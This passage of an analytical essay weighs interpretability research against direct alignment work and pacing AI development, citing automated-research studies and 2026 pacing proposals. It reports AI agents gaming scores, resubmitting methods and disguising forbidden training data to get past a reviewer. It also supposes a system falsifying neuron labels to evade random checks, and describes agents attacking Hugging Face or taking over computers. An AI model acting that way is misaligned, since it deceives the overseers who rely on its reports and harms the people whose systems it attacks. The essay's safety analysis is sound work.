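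Finally, interpretability research may speed up AI, as Segerie feared. The gains in the model are so small that a slight acceleration could cancel them. If the first funder's project brought dangerous systems a little closer, lowering *a* by 0.0006, it would do more harm than good. Direct work on alignment can also speed up AI, because a better-behaved system is a better product. The risk of acceleration therefore isn't automatically a reason to prefer direct work.

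### Whether the tools will arrive in time

In April 2025 Amodei said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035. He called this an "MRI for AI". He also thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, the systems might arrive three to nine years before reliable ways to diagnose them. He described this as a race, and considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems work.

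Anthropic's goal of being able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027 had an earlier deadline but was less demanding, because the tools could miss some problems and wouldn't have to work on much more advanced systems. Amodei's bet suggests he wasn't confident of having a full scanner by then.

The published evidence from late 2026 doesn't suggest that Anthropic has reached its 2027 goal of detecting most model problems. AI agents using natural language autoencoders still missed a planted motive in most attempts, and Anthropic's pre-release audits didn't reveal how reckless its models could be in hacking exercises. Even a tool that detects most problems could leave the risk almost unchanged if it misses the most dangerous ones. Anthropic's interpretability team has turned to work that should help within 6 to 18 months, which fits a 2027 goal but makes less use of the later years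 in Amodei's bet.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) are no more encouraging in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a broader survey of whether understanding models makes them safer. They say it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle badly. They also warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. This supports a low t for demanding standards, at least if people continue to do most of the research.

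### Whether AI systems can do the research

Nanda declined to predict what thousands of AI systems working on interpretability could achieve. The best recent evidence about automated safety research comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, in small open models.

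For each behaviour, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing ways to train the model, testing each in about half an hour on a single chip, and reading one another's results. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model. The score for each safety benchmark was

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score),

and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five of these. A geometric mean rewards methods that improve every benchmark. For example, a method that closed 50%, 50% and 4% of the gap on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of about 35% but a geometric mean of about 22%.

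The best methods improved all ten behaviours. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. They mostly held in open-ended conversations of up to five turns in which another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour. Agents that worked on only one benchmark did not find methods that generalised, so their success depended on people having several good tests for each problem.

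Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea for one of seven behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea for every behaviour, taking 6.4 hours on average and costing about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck. Agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own, which is a more telling comparison.

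In another experiment, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model. This suggests that a developer could use one model to help align a stronger successor, at least when the two are close in ability and the failures are easy to measure.

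In the model's terms, these results concern ε. The agents made systems behave better without explaining the systems' computations, so the study provides little evidence about t. It supports Segerie's preference for direct work on problems that developers can already measure, but it doesn't help much with the bookkeeping system that behaves honestly until it controls the company's bank account. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents can't improve a score when no benchmark exists for the failure, and that some failures may appear only during days of work, which would make each experiment far slower.

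Agents could try to improve interpretability in the same way, using auditing games or tests of whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour. The tests would have to be good, because agents will exploit any weaknesses. For example, an agent told to improve only the reconstruction score of a natural language autoencoder could do so without making the autoencoder's descriptions more accurate.

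Automation also speeds up AI development. Suppose interpretability needs five more years of work at human speed and dangerous AI needs two. If automation makes both ten times faster, interpretability takes six months and dangerous AI takes about 2.4, so interpretability still arrives too late. If AI development becomes only three times faster while interpretability becomes ten times faster, dangerous AI takes eight months and interpretability arrives first. Chen and colleagues worry that automation will instead speed up AI development more, because it is easier to measure whether a system has become more capable than whether it has become more aligned.

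### Whether people can trust the explanations

Automated researchers will produce far more explanations than people can read. AI agents have already described neurons for Cammarata and his colleagues. Occasional mistakes in such descriptions do little harm for most purposes, but they are more dangerous when a developer uses the descriptions to decide whether a system is safe. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks.

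A researcher who tries many explanations will eventually find one that passes a test by luck. If a test wrongly passes 5% of false explanations and an agent tries 150 false ones, about seven or eight will pass. A second test on fresh data, with the same error rate, would usually remove nearly all of those. Chen and colleagues protected their results in a similar way. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a better score. Some agents also disguised forbidden training data to get it past a reviewer. None of the cheating they caught ended up in the reported results. But Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and judged the suspected cheating, so its blind spots could have affected all three.

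Random checks are good at detecting honest mistakes but bad at detecting deliberate falsification. Suppose an AI system labels a million neurons and people check 10,000 of the labels at random. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the sample will contain about 500 errors, enough to estimate the error rate well. But if the system has falsified only ten labels, on the neurons that matter for a hidden plan, the chance that the sample contains any of them is less than 10% (1 − 0.99^10).

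In its November 2026 announcement of the survey, the University of Oxford lists five things to check in an explanation: how accurately it identifies the processes behind a behaviour, how completely it explains them, whether the findings are consistent, whether testing can verify them, and how easily people can understand them. Developers could automate much of the work on the first four. They could also use a weaker model they have more reason to trust, or several unrelated models, to check a stronger model's explanations. If people can't follow the result, they still have to trust the systems that checked it, and need some evidence that those systems are aligned. Automation therefore raises t more easily for a useful signal, which people can test against known cases, than for a guarantee.

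### Buying time with a lead

If a and t are both low, neither kind of research improves the odds much, and the remaining option is to delay the deadline. In 2025 Amodei proposed using export controls on advanced chips to give the United States and other democracies a one- or two-year lead over China. They could then use part of that lead to get interpretability working before they built truly powerful AI. He thought even this much extra time might determine whether interpretability was ready by then.

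On his own dates, the plan needed some luck. Suppose, as a crude reading of his bet, that the scanner is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2030 and 2035. Delaying powerful AI from 2027 to 2029 would then leave t at zero. If powerful AI were due in 2030, the same two-year delay would raise t from 0 to 0.4. If a scanner raised the chance of success from 0.40 to 0.60, the delay would add 0.08, eighty times the gain from the second funder's project. The delay would also give other alignment research more time, so a would rise as well. (It would cost vastly more than one research project, so the comparison shows only how much time can matter.)

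Amodei doubted at the time that any slowdown was possible, even among companies in democratic countries, because AI is worth so much money. He thought compelling evidence of danger might just make one possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. By September 2026 he had changed his mind about slowing down, but for other reasons. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) cites the growing use of AI to build better AI, and the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over computers across the internet. People noticed both dangers by observing behaviour, whereas he had expected the warning to come from interpretability.

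He also argued that extra time is worth more now than it was in 2023. Researchers could have done little with it then, because models were too weak to deceive or scheme coherently, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models a rich source of evidence about alignment, and thinks another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists interpretability as one use of that time, along with more careful operations, alignment work, and testing and evaluation. Interpretability no longer has the special place it had in his 2025 proposal.

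A slowdown could help interpretability more than some other kinds of safety work, because interpretability tools usually lag behind the newest models. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that researchers could keep studying existing models while companies stopped building stronger ones. Researchers might then understand one generation thoroughly before the next arrived. They would still need to check whether that understanding applies to the next generation, which Amodei's plan would eventually let companies build.

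### Who would slow down, and for how long

Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, democratic countries would coordinate safety standards and limits on the pace of AI, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps its promises, but that alone doesn't slow AI development.

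Rodriguez explains that companies probably won't go further on their own because a company that holds back a model loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. All the companies could want a slowdown while none wants to go first. She notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Anthropic has the same problem. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin pointed out that the company had dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied with examples of costly restraint, including the delay of Mythos.

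Governments could solve this problem, but they were reluctant. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. In a *ModelTalk* discussion with Schneider and Sun, Lambert argues that a limit on how fast the frontier moves would be hard to write or enforce because nobody can measure the frontier. He still prefers pacing to a pause. A long delay would also postpone real benefits, such as new cancer treatments, and someone who thinks *a* is already high may decide the delay isn't worth it.

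In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejected stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He suggested instead a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very uncertain estimates, for which Lifland generously assumed that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if it remained in force throughout.

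If the scanner has a 20% chance of arriving in any given year, a two-week delay adds less than one percentage point to t, a two-month delay about three, and a five-month delay about eight. Such delays are worth having if they require little sacrifice, but they can't make up for a shortfall of several years.

Lifland doesn't believe anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI systems speeding up the research. He expects that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower AI progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume as slowly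 as they could without losing.

Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he says that whether developers keep control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and that competent operations and moderate caution may not be enough for systems much stronger than today's. They disagree mostly about a. If a is already fairly high, a year or two of careful work could be enough, but if it is close to 0.05, a lead of that length would help only if interpretability or some other method happened to be nearly ready.
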